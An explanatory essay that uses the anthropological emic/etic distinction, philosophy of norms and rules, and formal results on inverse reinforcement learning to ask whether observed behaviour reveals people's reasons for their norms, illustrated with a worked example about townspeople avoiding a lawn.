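# Can learning from observed behavior recover the reasons people hold their norms?

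## What is the difference between an insider's and an outsider's account of a norm?

Anthropologists call an insider's account of a practice emic and an outsider's account etic. An emic account uses the categories and reasons that participants recognize, while an etic account uses an observer's categories, which participants need not share. The terms come from 1950s linguistics, but the distinction also applies to AI. Developers who want an AI system to act as people wish often have it infer those wishes from behavior, which is also most of what a stranger in a foreign town has to go on. Anthropologists argued for decades about how much a stranger can learn that way.

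During fieldwork in a small Brazilian town, the American anthropologist Marvin Harris noticed that some children came to school or the weekly market wearing only one shoe or sandal. When he asked the children and their parents about it, they told him that two shoes were better. Brothers and sisters were sharing a pair, which was an important saving for a poor household. As Harris (1976) wrote in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*, an observer could reasonably have guessed instead that the children liked going barefoot and so preferred one shoe to two.

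The guess fitted what Harris had seen, but it got the children's preference backwards. Watching at the school gate for more mornings might not have exposed the error. A sharper observer could perhaps have noticed that siblings were wearing the left and right shoes of the same pair, but would still not have known that each child wanted two shoes. Giving the children a second pair would have been a better test, because they would have left it at home if they preferred bare feet, and each worn two shoes to school if they had been sharing.

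### Phonetic and phonemic, etic and emic

Kenneth Pike coined the words in 1954, according to Headland (2004), *Kenneth Lee Pike*. Pike was an American linguist and missionary who for decades led the Summer Institute of Linguistics, which studies little-known languages in order to translate the Bible into them. He had come to the subject by living among Mixtec speakers in southern Mexico, where he went in 1935. Neither he nor they knew Spanish, so he had to learn their language without a shared one. A person in that position hears many differences of sound and does not know which of them matter.

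In linguistics, phonetics classifies speech sounds by how the body produces them and what sound waves result, and its categories apply to any language. Phonemics describes the contrasts that speakers of one language use, mostly without knowing it, to tell words apart. Mostowlansky and Rota (2020), in *Emic and etic*, give the example of *rip* and *lip*, which English speakers hear as two words, so r and l are separate phonemes in English. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the r in *great* quite differently, yet English speakers hear the same word from both. Two sounds are different phonemes if a native speaker hears a different word when one replaces the other and the rest of the word stays the same. Instruments detect many differences that don't change the word, such as the puff of breath that follows the first p in *paper* but not the second.

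Pike took the terms "emic" and "etic" from "phonemic" and "phonetic" and applied them to all human behavior. In one of his examples, two statements in a parliament may match word for word, though one speaker wants to pass the bill and the other wants to block it by prolonging the debate. For Pike, an emic unit of behavior pairs a form with a purpose and has its proper slot, as the collection plate comes after the sermon in a church service. In Harris's account of how the test of contrast would apply to the shoes, a researcher would ask the townspeople whether wearing one shoe and wearing two are the same kind of act with the same purpose, and whether each is appropriate for a child walking to school. Their judgments decide whether the difference is emic.

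The analyst builds an emic account from people's many small judgments (same or different, fitting or not) rather than transcribing what they say about themselves. Harris accepted that the resulting structure may be partly unconscious, and hardly any English speaker could state the rule about the two p's. With customs, people can more often state the rule, and emic researchers routinely ask plain questions such as "What is this for?"

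### A first step or an end in itself

Pike thought of etic description as a starting point. A fieldworker has only outside categories at first, and gradually replaces them with the categories of the people under study. In principle the replacement would be complete, Pike wrote, though "probably never in practice". Harris quoted this program in order to reject it. He founded cultural materialism, a school that explains customs by economic, ecological and technical conditions. He valued the patterns that etic analysis finds in people's behavior for their own sake, whether or not those people have noticed them. He wanted to explain where the two kinds of account agree and where they differ. In his study of Indian cattle, for example, farmers' statements about their calves did not match the calves' death rates.

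Harris also made the stronger claim that even perfect knowledge of people's emic rules, the rules one needs to act like a native, does not let anyone predict accurately what they will do. He put this claim in the title of a 1975 article. Videotapes from New York households, which Harris discussed for another purpose, are relevant here. Members of those households failed to comply with one another's requests about one and a half times as often as they complied. One mother told her eight-year-old son to leave the dog alone twelve times in thirty-four minutes, and objected to the radio's noise or to his touching it thirteen times in under fifty minutes. Someone relying on a rule that sons obey their mothers would have predicted his behavior poorly. The tapes also don't show what the mother meant. She may have wanted obedience, or only to show disapproval, and Harris held that one would have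 to ask her.

This supports a modest version of the claim, that rules alone predict conduct badly, which people with no stake in cultural materialism also accept. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) imagines a culture where many people condemn corruption and the law forbids it, yet bribery flourishes. Knowing that a person condemns corruption is then not enough to predict whether that person will pay a bribe. But Bicchieri concludes that a good prediction needs further facts about the situation and the cues in it, which is a weaker claim than Harris's view that the rules give no basis for accurate prediction at all.

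Pike thought that Harris had claimed too much for the observer, because scientists belong to a community with its own language and habits, and their etic categories are that community's emic ones. Harris conceded that this was partly true but replied that scientific categories are special because they have to be useful for comparing societies and testing theories about them. They debated this before some 600 anthropologists in Phoenix in 1988. According to Mostowlansky and Rota, the four-and-a-half-hour session produced a list of disputed questions but no agreed definition. Anthropologists have since mostly stopped using the word "etic", but Pike's point applies to machines with little change. An AI system that learns from behavior records it in features that its designers chose or in data that they collected, and those designers also belong to a community with its own language and habits.

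Whether a distinction is emic or etic depends on whether it belongs to the participants or the observer. How many societies draw it is a separate matter for research. People often use emic to mean "specific to one culture" and etic to mean "universal", partly because of Pike. The second chapter of his *Language in Relation to a Unified Theory* puts the first characteristic of the two standpoints under the heading "Cross-Cultural Versus Specific", although a later heading reads "Caution – Not a Dichotomy". Harris was astonished that colleagues took that first characteristic for the definition. People in a great many societies sort their relatives by generation and by sex, but Harris still counted these categories as emic because they are in the heads of the people who do the sorting. Ward Goodenough, a leading figure on the other side, called the same categories etic, so the shorthand is not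 just a beginner's mistake. An observer can also describe a single household on a single morning in etic terms, down to the minute, as with the dog and the radio.

A dispute over households on Truk, an island group in the Pacific, illustrates the difference. Goodenough and another anthropologist, John Fischer, both took censuses there and classified the households differently. In one kind of household, a married man lived with his father, who lived with his own mother-in-law. Fischer classed this as residence with the husband's father. Goodenough classed it as residence with the husband's mother's brother, even though the mother's brother lived elsewhere, because the Trukese traced descent through women and, by their own principles, could not be choosing the father's home as such. Appell (1973), in *The Distinction Between Ethnography and Ethnology and Other Issues in Cognitive Structuralism*,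 recounts Goodenough's conclusion that people choose where to live by their own culture's criteria, and that the anthropologist's criteria are irrelevant. Harris thought Fischer's label at least as good, since residence on Truk was moving away from the old pattern. Both labels describe the same living arrangement, but Goodenough's uses Trukese categories and Fischer's uses an anthropologist's.

For the same reason, "insider" and "outsider" are only convenient glosses for "emic" and "etic". An outsider can write an emic account, and an insider can give an etic one by telling an observer how many people were in the room.

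### What makes a practice a norm

A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and may enforce. One shoe per child was thrifty. It was also a norm if the neighbors expected it, but Harris does not report whether they did.

Bicchieri argues that no record of behavior is enough by itself to identify norms. Everyone in a town may brush their teeth each morning without there being a norm, since each person would continue even if the others stopped. Prohibitions are even harder to identify, because an observer who sees people not staring at strangers can't tell whether they are following a norm or just aren't interested. And some norms shape conduct even though hardly anyone visibly follows them. Bicchieri cites the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers described in Colin Turnbull's 1972 study, whose norms obliged them to share game and repay favors. The Ik mended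 their leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would have to return, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid anyone with a claim to a share. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few, and might have concluded that the Ik had no such norm.

Bicchieri defines a social norm by the expectations that support it. A review of Bicchieri's later book, *Norms in the Wild* (2017), quotes the formal definition from the earlier one. In plain words, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a certain kind of situation, and prefer to conform to it there on condition that they believe both that enough other people conform and that enough other people think they ought to conform, and perhaps will punish them if they do not. *Diagnosing Norms* (Bicchieri 2017) calls these beliefs empirical and normative expectations,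 respectively. A normative expectation is a belief about other people's beliefs, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso call a second-order belief in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*.

So the preference for conforming is conditional, which is hard to see from outside while the conditions hold. To reveal it, Bicchieri suggests asking someone who habitually tells the truth whether they would continue in a world where people systematically lied. They may never have thought about it, but if they say that would be foolish, their honesty depended on other people's. Researchers can also measure people's expectations by asking about them.

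### Motive, rationale and function

"The reason" behind a norm can mean three different things. Imagine a fishing village that closes its lagoon for one month each year. The villagers justify the closure as respect for their ancestors, to whom the month belongs. This is the norm's rationale, the considerations that members of the group take to justify it. One fisherman doesn't care about the ancestors and stays ashore because his neighbor paid a fine last year. Fear of the fine is his motive, which is what moves a particular person to comply on a particular occasion. The fish also spawn during that month, so the closure preserves the fish and, with them, the fishermen who keep up the custom. This is the norm's function, an effect that explains why the norm persists, whether or not anyone knows of it.

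Suppose the water warms and the fish begin to spawn six weeks earlier. A newcomer who had learned only about the fine would fish whenever the warden was away, while one who had worked out the biology would move the closure to match the spawning. The villagers would think both had misunderstood the reason for the closure, and would keep observing the ancestors' month. They might change their minds on hearing about the fish, but then they would be adopting a new rationale.

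Function is the one of the three that an outsider is best placed to find and most tempted to mistake for the others. Bicchieri warns against confusing the observer's point of view with the actor's. A norm may benefit the people who follow it, but that may hardly be why they follow it, since most of the time they are unaware of the benefit. Some norms may not have a useful effect at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, the goal that a norm serves is usually not why it emerged, and many norms are inefficient and widely unpopular.

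A rationale, by contrast, is emic by definition. Motives don't fit neatly into either category. They exist in people's minds, but each belongs to an individual, and the fisherman's motive is not among the reasons his village would give to defend the closure.

### Three methods that learn from conduct

Several kinds of AI system now stand roughly where Harris stood at the school gate.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) systems observe the behavior of a person or agent, called the demonstrator, assume that this behavior pursues something, and search for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, higher for what the agent supposedly wants more. From a driver's trips, an IRL system might infer how much the driver cares about speed compared with distance from other cars, and it could then use the same reward function to plan its own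 trips. The method is called "inverse" because it reverses an older technique, reinforcement learning, in which the designer supplies the reward and the system finds the behavior. An IRL system that watched the Brazilian children but couldn't represent a shortage of shoes could easily give one shoe a higher number than two shoes.

A norm-learning system infers which acts a group permits, requires or forbids from the group's conduct and sanctions. A sanction is a penalty or show of disapproval that follows a breach of a norm. A system that observed a library for a week would find that readers whisper, and that the few who talk aloud get stares or a word from the librarian. It could conclude that the library forbids loud talk. The stares help to distinguish a prohibition from a shared habit, which was difficult in the toothbrush example. But the system couldn't tell from them whether the rule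 is meant to protect other readers' concentration or to show deference to the place.

In preference modeling, people compare two items, often two chatbot answers to the same question, and say which is better. Developers then train a model to predict such choices. This preference model, or reward model, scores new answers, and developers can use the scores to train the chatbot. But a choice may not reveal the reason behind it. To explain what "preference" means, Bicchieri gives the example of someone who adores chocolate but chooses vanilla ice cream over it because of an allergy. A model trained only on those choices would correctly predict vanilla, but the choices would give no basis for predicting that the same person would eagerly choose an imitation chocolate without the allergen.

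### Looking for reasons with an observer's tools

All of these methods try to learn what is in people's heads, whether that is what they want, what they consider binding, or what they prefer. IRL and norm learning do this by observing behavior, but Harris wrote that watching what people do in the natural course of events "leads to etic not emic distinctions". He did not think it impossible to infer thoughts from conduct, but he said that strangers who try go wrong by projecting their own ideas, as in his example of the shoes.

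Under Pike's less strict wording, two units differ emically when they elicit different responses from people acting within the system. Read literally, this would let a learner find emic distinctions just by watching, because a group that punishes one act and ignores another has responded differently to them. Norm learning from sanctions depends on this literal reading, which Harris ruled out by requiring the response to be an answer to a question.

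Preference modeling is an odder case because it involves asking people which of two answers they prefer. This comparison resembles the linguist's substitution test, but the linguist changes one sound and keeps the rest of the word, whereas two chatbot answers usually differ in many respects. The developer also chooses the options and frames the question, and Harris held that informants who answer within an observer's categories are giving etic descriptions.

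Robbins Burling, an anthropologist whom Harris was answering, came close to saying that the reasons do not matter as long as the predictions are right. He judged a rule by how well it accounts for observable facts, and treated whether it exists in anybody's mind as a separate question. Harris agreed that a rule need not be in anyone's head if it only summarizes who lives with whom, but he objected when the rule was supposed to account for people's own judgments.

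An AI system acting on people's behalf needs those judgments because it will meet situations where it has no conduct of theirs to copy, and it should still act in ways they would accept. This also makes Harris's claim that emic rules do not predict behavior much less of a problem. For such a system, predicting whether the son will leave the dog alone matters less than knowing what the family would think proper.

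Harris checked emic rules in this way. An analyst learns that an inferred rule is wrong when it fails to predict what informants judge appropriate. For example, an observer might know that a people forbids sexual relations between close relatives, but wrongly expect them to say that certain cousins must not marry. Harris acknowledged that if two rival rules predict the judgments equally well, the check cannot show which one is in people's heads.

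## When do different reasons produce the same behavior?

Even very simple conduct can produce the tie that Harris conceded, in which two rules fit people's judgments equally well. Suppose the people of a town always walk around a certain lawn, and a visitor wonders why. The town may have sown new seed, and feet would crush the seedlings; the ground may be sacred; or people may fear a fine for crossing. The seed and the sacredness would be rationales, while fear of the fine would be a motive. All three explanations could be true at once, but the arithmetic is easier if exactly one explains the detours.

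The visitor has no idea which it is and gives each a probability of 1/3. Whichever is true, a passer-by should go around about 99 times in 100, which leaves a little room for people who are drunk or late. The visitor then watches a hundred people, and they all go around. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, compares any two hypotheses A and B like this:

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

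A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Given a hundred detours, each of the three reasons has a likelihood of 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 0.37. The likelihood ratio between any two of them is therefore 1, so the detours don't change the odds. An observer who initially thought the sacred ground twice as likely as the fine to be the reason would still think so after another thousand detours.

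After watching a hundred detours in a row, the visitor can be practically certain that people follow a pattern. If each person were equally likely to cross or go around, the chance of that sequence would be less than one in 10^30. But the visitor knows no more about the reason for the detours than on the first morning.

A contrast case, in which the candidate reasons predict different conduct, helps the visitor tell them apart. In summer, when the grass has grown thick, the visitor sees someone go around. If the seed had been the reason, most people would now cross and only a few would keep off out of habit, so the likelihood of going around is 0.1. It is still 0.99 if the ground is sacred or if people fear the fine. Later, on a day with no warden about, someone else goes around. The likelihood of this is 0.2 if people only fear the fine, since a walker can't be sure that nobody is watching.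 It is still 0.1 if they are protecting seed and 0.99 if the ground is sacred.

| What the visitor has seen | New seed | Sacred ground | Fear of a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100 ordinary detours | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One more, with the grass grown | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One more, with no warden present | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.17 |

Watching two passers-by in the right circumstances separated explanations that watching a hundred in other circumstances could not. But suppose another possible explanation is that people keep off the lawn to honor the town's founder, who is buried there. This predicts a detour in every case so far, just as sacredness does. If the two explanations split the original probability of 1/3 equally, each ends at about 0.41, and they stay equal however many people the visitor watches in summer or on the warden's day off. To separate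 them, the visitor would need to see what people do after a change that removes one reason but not the other, for example if the town moved the grave or a priest declared the ground ordinary.

These likelihoods are invented, and real ones are rarely exactly equal. If fear of the fine produced detours 98 times in 100 instead of 99, a hundred ordinary detours would favor sacred ground by nearly 3 to 1. But to use that difference, the visitor would have to know the compliance rate for each reason to within one percentage point, which nobody does. Rougher guesses are enough on the warden's day off. If the visitor put the chance that a fearful walker detours that day at 0.5 instead of 0.2, a detour would still favor sacred ground over fear by about 2 to 1.

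The calculation also treats each passer-by as independent evidence, but the behavior of a hundred people who copy one another may reflect only one person's decision. And it divides the probability only among the reasons the visitor thought of. If the townspeople avoided the lawn because they knew wasps were nesting there, and the visitor hadn't considered that, the visitor would still end up 82 percent sure that the ground was sacred.

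### What keeps reasons tied

The most common obstacle to telling reasons apart is that circumstances haven't varied enough. If the warden patrols only while the grass is young, an observer can't tell whether people stay off it to protect the seed or to avoid a fine. Pike believed that an observer could often work out the purpose of an act from where it occurs and what people say about where it would be appropriate. Harris compares this to the way a linguist works out what *-ly* contributes to *lovingly* from the words that end in it. The method is hard to apply in a town with only one lawn, because it needs an act that occurs in some settings and not in others.

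A walker may also have more than one sufficient reason. A woman might hold the ground sacred and also dread the fine. She goes around even on the warden's day off, so the visitor concludes that the fine played no part. But she would also go around if the ground lost its sacredness while the warden was on duty, and the visitor could then conclude just as confidently that its sacredness played no part. Her behavior changes only when both reasons disappear. In the table, "sacred, and also afraid" would have had the same likelihoods as "sacred" in every row. The no-warden case is therefore evidence that fear isn't necessary for the detour, but it doesn't show whether fear would have been enough.

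Enforcement makes people's reasons harder to infer from their behavior. If a warden catches everyone who breaks a norm, devout and indifferent people will behave the same way, and the better the warden, the fewer violations an observer sees. The reasons are therefore hardest to infer for the norms that a group enforces most effectively, which are often the ones it cares about most.

Members of a group can also keep the same norm for different reasons. The town's older residents may revere the ground, while the gardeners worry about the grass and the teenagers about the fine. A visitor who assumes they all share one reason may infer one that nobody holds. If 70 people in 100 go around on the warden's day off, perhaps 70 are devout and 30 are not, or perhaps everyone is lukewarm and goes around only some of the time. The visitor can't distinguish these cases by seeing a hundred strangers once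 each, but can by seeing a few regulars many times, since the devout ones will go around every time.

Finally, perhaps nobody remembers a reason for the detour. People say that they have always done it this way, and each goes around because the others expect it. The detour then has motives, and may have a function, but it no longer has a rationale. If an archivist discovered that the lawn covers a plague pit, that would explain how the custom began, but it would not be today's townspeople's rationale. The visitor's calculation would not reveal that there is no rationale, because the probabilities must add up to one, so some rationale on the list will still rank as most probable.

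### The observer of the traffic light

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, imagined someone who watches a traffic signal on a busy street for some time and reports only that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red. This observer treats the light as a sign of what people will do, as clouds are a sign of rain. The observer can also learn that deviations from normal conduct usually meet with hostility, and so can live in the society without getting into trouble. For the drivers, however, the red light is a reason to stop, and another driver's running it is a reason for hostility, not merely grounds for predicting it. Hart thought that an observer who leaves this out misses a whole dimension of the drivers' social life and cannot describe them as having rules at all.

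Hart's observer keeps "austerely" to regularities, which limits what the observer may include in a description. Conduct can still contain evidence of how drivers regard the light. If some drivers stop at three in the morning on an empty road, for example, that is evidence that they are following a rule. An AI system trained only to predict what people do next is in roughly the position of Hart's observer. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) system goes further by inferring a goal from people's behavior, though it may infer the wrong one.

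Scott Shapiro argues in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006) that Hart's "internal point of view" is the attitude of people who accept a rule as a standard for themselves and others. Readers often take the phrase more broadly, to mean the view of insiders generally, which would make it another name for the emic. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the law as it looks to a "bad man" who obeys only to avoid penalties. That man is also an insider, and a full emic account of his town would include him, but he does not accept its rules.

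Shapiro reads Hart as saying that people who accept a rule intend to conform to it, criticize those who do not, refrain from criticizing the critics, and express their criticism in words like "ought" and "wrong". An observer can check for most of this. If someone crosses the lawn and a neighbor shouts, the bystanders' reaction is evidence of whether the town has a rule. The town probably has one if they think the shouting is fair, but it may have only a habit of not crossing if they tell the neighbor to mind his own business.

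Hart argues that in a society with no officials, where the only pressure comes from one's neighbors, people who obey purely from fear can only be a minority, because otherwise there would be too little pressure to fear. So if the lawn has no warden and people still scold those who cross it, fear probably doesn't explain everyone's obedience. This argument is good but not conclusive. Neighbors sometimes scold because each assumes the others care, and that assumption alone can sustain a rule for a while.

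All this can show an observer that a regularity is an accepted rule, but not why people accept it. In a passage that Shapiro quotes, Hart says that people who accept a legal system voluntarily may do so from long-term self-interest, concern for others, an unreflecting inherited attitude, or a wish to do as others do. They can even accept a rule that they think is morally objectionable. Two towns might conform, scold and say "ought" in the same way, one for the sake of a god and the other for the sake of a founder. Hart did not need to distinguish between such reasons to argue that law cannot be reduced to threats.

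### Puzzles about extending any rule

On a more pessimistic view, no amount of past conduct determines what comes next. Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of this argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. People infer that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, but the same evidence fits the hypothesis that they will be blue.

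Goodman's riddle about induction is easy to apply to the lawn. Every detour so far fits the norm "go around until the end of 2030, and straight across after that". Watching can't refute this norm before 2031, and the visitor dismisses it by giving it a tiny prior probability, just as they dismiss the hypothesis that emeralds first examined after some date will be blue. The riddle applies to all induction, so a learner that can predict tomorrow's weather has already made some assumption to get past it.

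Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have projected it from past cases to new ones much more often. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this fails, and it is hard to see why a community's verbal habits should bear on the color of an emerald. But how townspeople will extend their rule to a second lawn or a flower bed does depend on the categories they are used to projecting. Entrenchment is therefore a useful guide to norms, provided that the observer uses the town's vocabulary and not an outside one, such as Fischer's label for the households on Truk, which was well entrenched among anthropologists.

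Saul Kripke pushed the doubt further in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", which gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every earlier sum fits both meanings. The skeptic then lets the person search their memory for anything that shows they meant plus. They may recall, for example, telling themselves to count out two heaps and then count the whole, but the skeptic can ask what they meant by "count".

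If this argument works, it applies to introspection as much as to observation. The townspeople would be no better able than the visitor to identify the fact that settles what their rule is, so Kripke's puzzle gives no reason to prefer interviews to watching. Kripke's own solution was to look at the community, which counts someone as meaning plus when their answers agree with other people's. This makes sense for norms too. If the town replaces half the lawn with plastic grass, the old rule may not settle whether people can walk there until they have argued about it, as lawyers have argued about what counts as a vehicle in a park. In that case, an observer who can't find the answer beforehand hasn't missed anything.

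### Translating a reason

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word might mean a set of undetached rabbit parts, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one of these means pointing at the others too. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to decide which local expression means "the same", and translating that expression differently can make the odd translations of "gavagai" fit the answers. Quine concluded that incompatible schemes of translation could each fit everything that speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact makes one of them right.

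In *Emics, Etics, and Social Objectivity* (1986), the philosopher Robert Feleppa discussed what Quine's argument about translation would mean for anthropology. An emic account reports people's categories in translation. The test of contrast relies on asking them whether two things are the same, and "same" is one of the words that Quine's linguist cannot pin down. Feleppa responded, roughly, by treating a translation less as a description of what informants have in mind than as a set of rules that lets two communities deal with each other and can work well or badly.

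Quine's thesis is about language in general, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is true. It also makes little difference to someone who wants to know how to behave in the town, because wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts, so a hunter who finds one has found the other. Ordinary mistranslation causes more trouble. If the townspeople's word for the lawn is closer to "dangerous" than to "sacred", a visitor who translates it as "sacred" may leave an offering there, though nobody else does. The visitor could correct this mistake by asking a few more questions, but no question could correct the kind Quine describes.

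So the puzzles of Goodman, Kripke and Quine would arise even for a learner that had nothing to do with norms. The lawn example raises further difficulties because people enforce norms, share them and hold opinions about them. Fines and other people's views of what is proper can change how a person behaves, but not the color of an emerald.

### Same verdicts, different reasons

Even if the visitor knew what the townspeople would permit in every imaginable contrast case, that would not always be enough to determine their reasons. In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List (2017) distinguish a moral theory's verdicts, meaning which options it permits in each situation, from its reasons structure. The reasons structure specifies which properties of the options matter in each situation and which sets of properties outweigh which. An option is permissible if its relevant properties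 weigh at least as much as those of every alternative. Each reasons structure yields one set of verdicts, but several structures can yield the same verdicts, much as different reward functions can produce the same best behavior.

Egoism, the theory that people should each pursue their own interest, has two versions that give the same verdicts about what anyone should do. In one, different things matter for different people, Ann's welfare when Ann is choosing and Bob's when Bob is. In the other, the same thing matters for everyone, namely the chooser's own welfare. Dietrich and List prove that whenever a reasons structure makes different properties matter in different situations, another structure yields the same verdicts while making the same properties matter everywhere. The second structure may have to use properties that an option has only in relation to its situation, such as promoting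 the chooser's own welfare. We therefore could not tell from a complete record of verdicts whether the townspeople think that sacredness matters here and turf matters in the next town, or that respect for local custom matters everywhere.

Other differences in reasons do show up in behavior. Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest must not take the biggest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, the guest may take only the small one, because the medium piece is now the biggest. No single ranking of the pieces can produce both results, because the first situation requires medium and small to tie, and the second requires small to rank above medium. An observer who sees both situations can infer that the norm depends on the whole plate, for example on which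 piece is the biggest.

That inference depends on how the observer describes the options. If "a medium piece with a bigger one beside it" and "a medium piece with nothing bigger beside it" count as two different options, a ranking will fit after all. If options are described so specifically that each exists in only one situation, a ranking can fit any verdicts, but it is then just a list of them. Dietrich and List reply that such a list explains nothing, and they consider only properties that are natural or salient to people. That seems right, but it means that verdicts reveal reasons only to an observer who already has some idea of what people find salient. A system that recorded each piece's weight and nothing about the rest of the plate would infer that a guest's taste in cake kept changing. Even with the right features, it would learn only that guests avoid the biggest piece, not whether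 they do so out of consideration for the others or to avoid looking greedy.

Philosophers disagree about how much the choice between moral theories matters when the theories give the same verdict on every act. Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories reach the same conclusions by different routes, and some philosophers, such as Jamie Dreier, think the choice between theories that always agree matters little. Dietrich and List answer that anyone who cares why an act is right should care which theory is true.

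Dreier's view is nearly right for an AI system that has to act on a group's behalf. If two reasons require the same behavior in every possible case, a system that picks the wrong one will never do the wrong thing because of it, though it may give a false answer when somebody asks why. But sacred ground and the founder's honor have required the same behavior only in the cases that have come up so far. If the town moves the grave, a system that guessed wrong will either keep avoiding a lawn that is now ordinary or walk across one that is still sacred.

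## What can inverse reinforcement learning identify?

To decide what to do after the town moves the grave, a system needs to know what the walkers wanted as well as which detours they took. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer what they wanted from what they did. The obstacle is that "there can be multiple different reasons for doing something", as Skalse and Abate (2024) put it informally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They and others have formalized this in theorems about which rewards an observer can and cannot tell apart.

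The theorems concern identifiability. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, apart from differences declared irrelevant. The theorems therefore address what a visitor still couldn't determine about the reward function after watching the lawn forever.

### The inverse problem

IRL usually represents the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state (the dynamics), a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.8, a reward one step away counts 80 percent as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts 64 percent as much. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

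In these terms, IRL starts with a policy and looks for a reward that would lead someone to follow it. An observer can estimate the policy and the dynamics by counting if the record is long enough and includes every action in every state, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The difficulty lies in inferring the reward from those estimates.

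Suppose a shop stands on the far side of the lawn. Reaching it gives a reward of 4, and each step subtracts 1. Crossing the grass takes one step and going around takes three. If nothing else mattered, crossing would give a total of 3 and going around a total of 1, so everyone would cross. But people go around, so the reward must include something else.

Reward A subtracts 5 for treading on the grass. Crossing is then worth -2, going around is still worth 1, and staying home is worth 0. Reward B has no penalty for treading on the grass but adds 5 for arriving by the path, perhaps because that is more dignified. Crossing is then worth 3 and going around 6. Going around is the best choice under either reward, so a walker who always makes the best choice will never reveal which reward they have.

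Now suppose roadworks block the path. Under A people stay home, because 0 is more than -2, while under B they cross the ground, because 3 is more than 0. A system that had inferred B from people who in fact hold A would cross, even though those people would rather go without groceries. It would have made no mistakes before the roadworks, so checking its behavior on ordinary days could not have revealed the error.

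A reward of zero everywhere also fits the behavior, because it makes every policy equally good, including one that goes around lawns. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that no series of experiments can rule this reward out, since someone who doesn't care what happens may do anything. They don't require a learner to identify such a person, which seems reasonable.

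### What occasional lapses reveal

Walkers who sometimes make the worse choice are more informative. Researchers commonly assume that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its value, so serious mistakes are rare and minor ones common. On one standard scale, a walker in the lawn example would go around about 20 times for every time they crossed. This ratio is the same under A and B, because going around is better than crossing by 3 in both.

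The number of people who stay home is different, however. Under A, the trip is worth only 1 more than staying home, so about 26 percent of people would stay home. Under B, it is worth 6 more, so only about 1 in 400 would. Someone watching people at the lawn can distinguish the two rewards only if they also know how many people stayed home.

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how far this kind of evidence goes. Their demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, whose weight λ sets how erratic the behavior is. They prove that the following reward produces the observed policy:

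reward(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the states that may follow)

Here π(a | s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, and v is any function that assigns a number to each state. For any v, the formula gives a reward under which the observed policy is the best one and v is the value of each state, the total that the demonstrator can expect from there on. Every reward under which the observed policy is best comes from this formula with some choice of v.

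With five states and three actions, there are fifteen unknown rewards. The policy provides only two independent numbers per state, because the three action probabilities must add up to one. These ten numbers can't determine all fifteen rewards, and the five remaining degrees of freedom are the five values of v.

So the policy shows how good each action is relative to the alternatives, counting its consequences, but not how much of that value comes from the action itself and how much from what follows. This is a serious gap for someone who wants to know people's reasons, because it leaves open whether people want a thing for its own sake or for what it brings. Many IRL methods fill the gap with an assumption that is easy to miss. According to Cao and colleagues, the widely used maximum-entropy approach is comparable to setting v to a constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator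 doesn't look ahead.

### From a fine to sacred ground in two steps

Suppose the town's warden catches one crossing in four, and anyone caught loses 25 to a fine in the next period, when rewards count for 0.8 of their present value. (The walk is too short for discounting to matter.) Crossing then has an expected cost of ¼ × 0.8 × 25 = 5, the same as the penalty for treading on the grass in reward A. People who fear the fine and people who revere the ground will therefore behave in the same way, including how often they cross.

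Two operations turn one reward into the other. One is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward for every step, where γ is the discount factor. Whatever a person gains by entering a state they lose again on leaving it, so their choices don't change. If γ is 0.8, "caught" has a potential of −25 and all other states have 0, shaping adds 25 to the reward for paying the fine, which cancels the penalty, and adds 0.8 × (−25) = −20 to the reward for getting caught. The new reward describes a walker who minds the embarrassment of getting caught rather than the payment.

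Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the other operation S′-redistribution. It moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If the walker is caught on one crossing in four and the penalty is 20, the average penalty is 5. An observer can explain the same behavior equally well by assigning a penalty of 5 to every crossing, caught or not. Under that second reward function, the walker dislikes treading on the grass itself rather than being caught.

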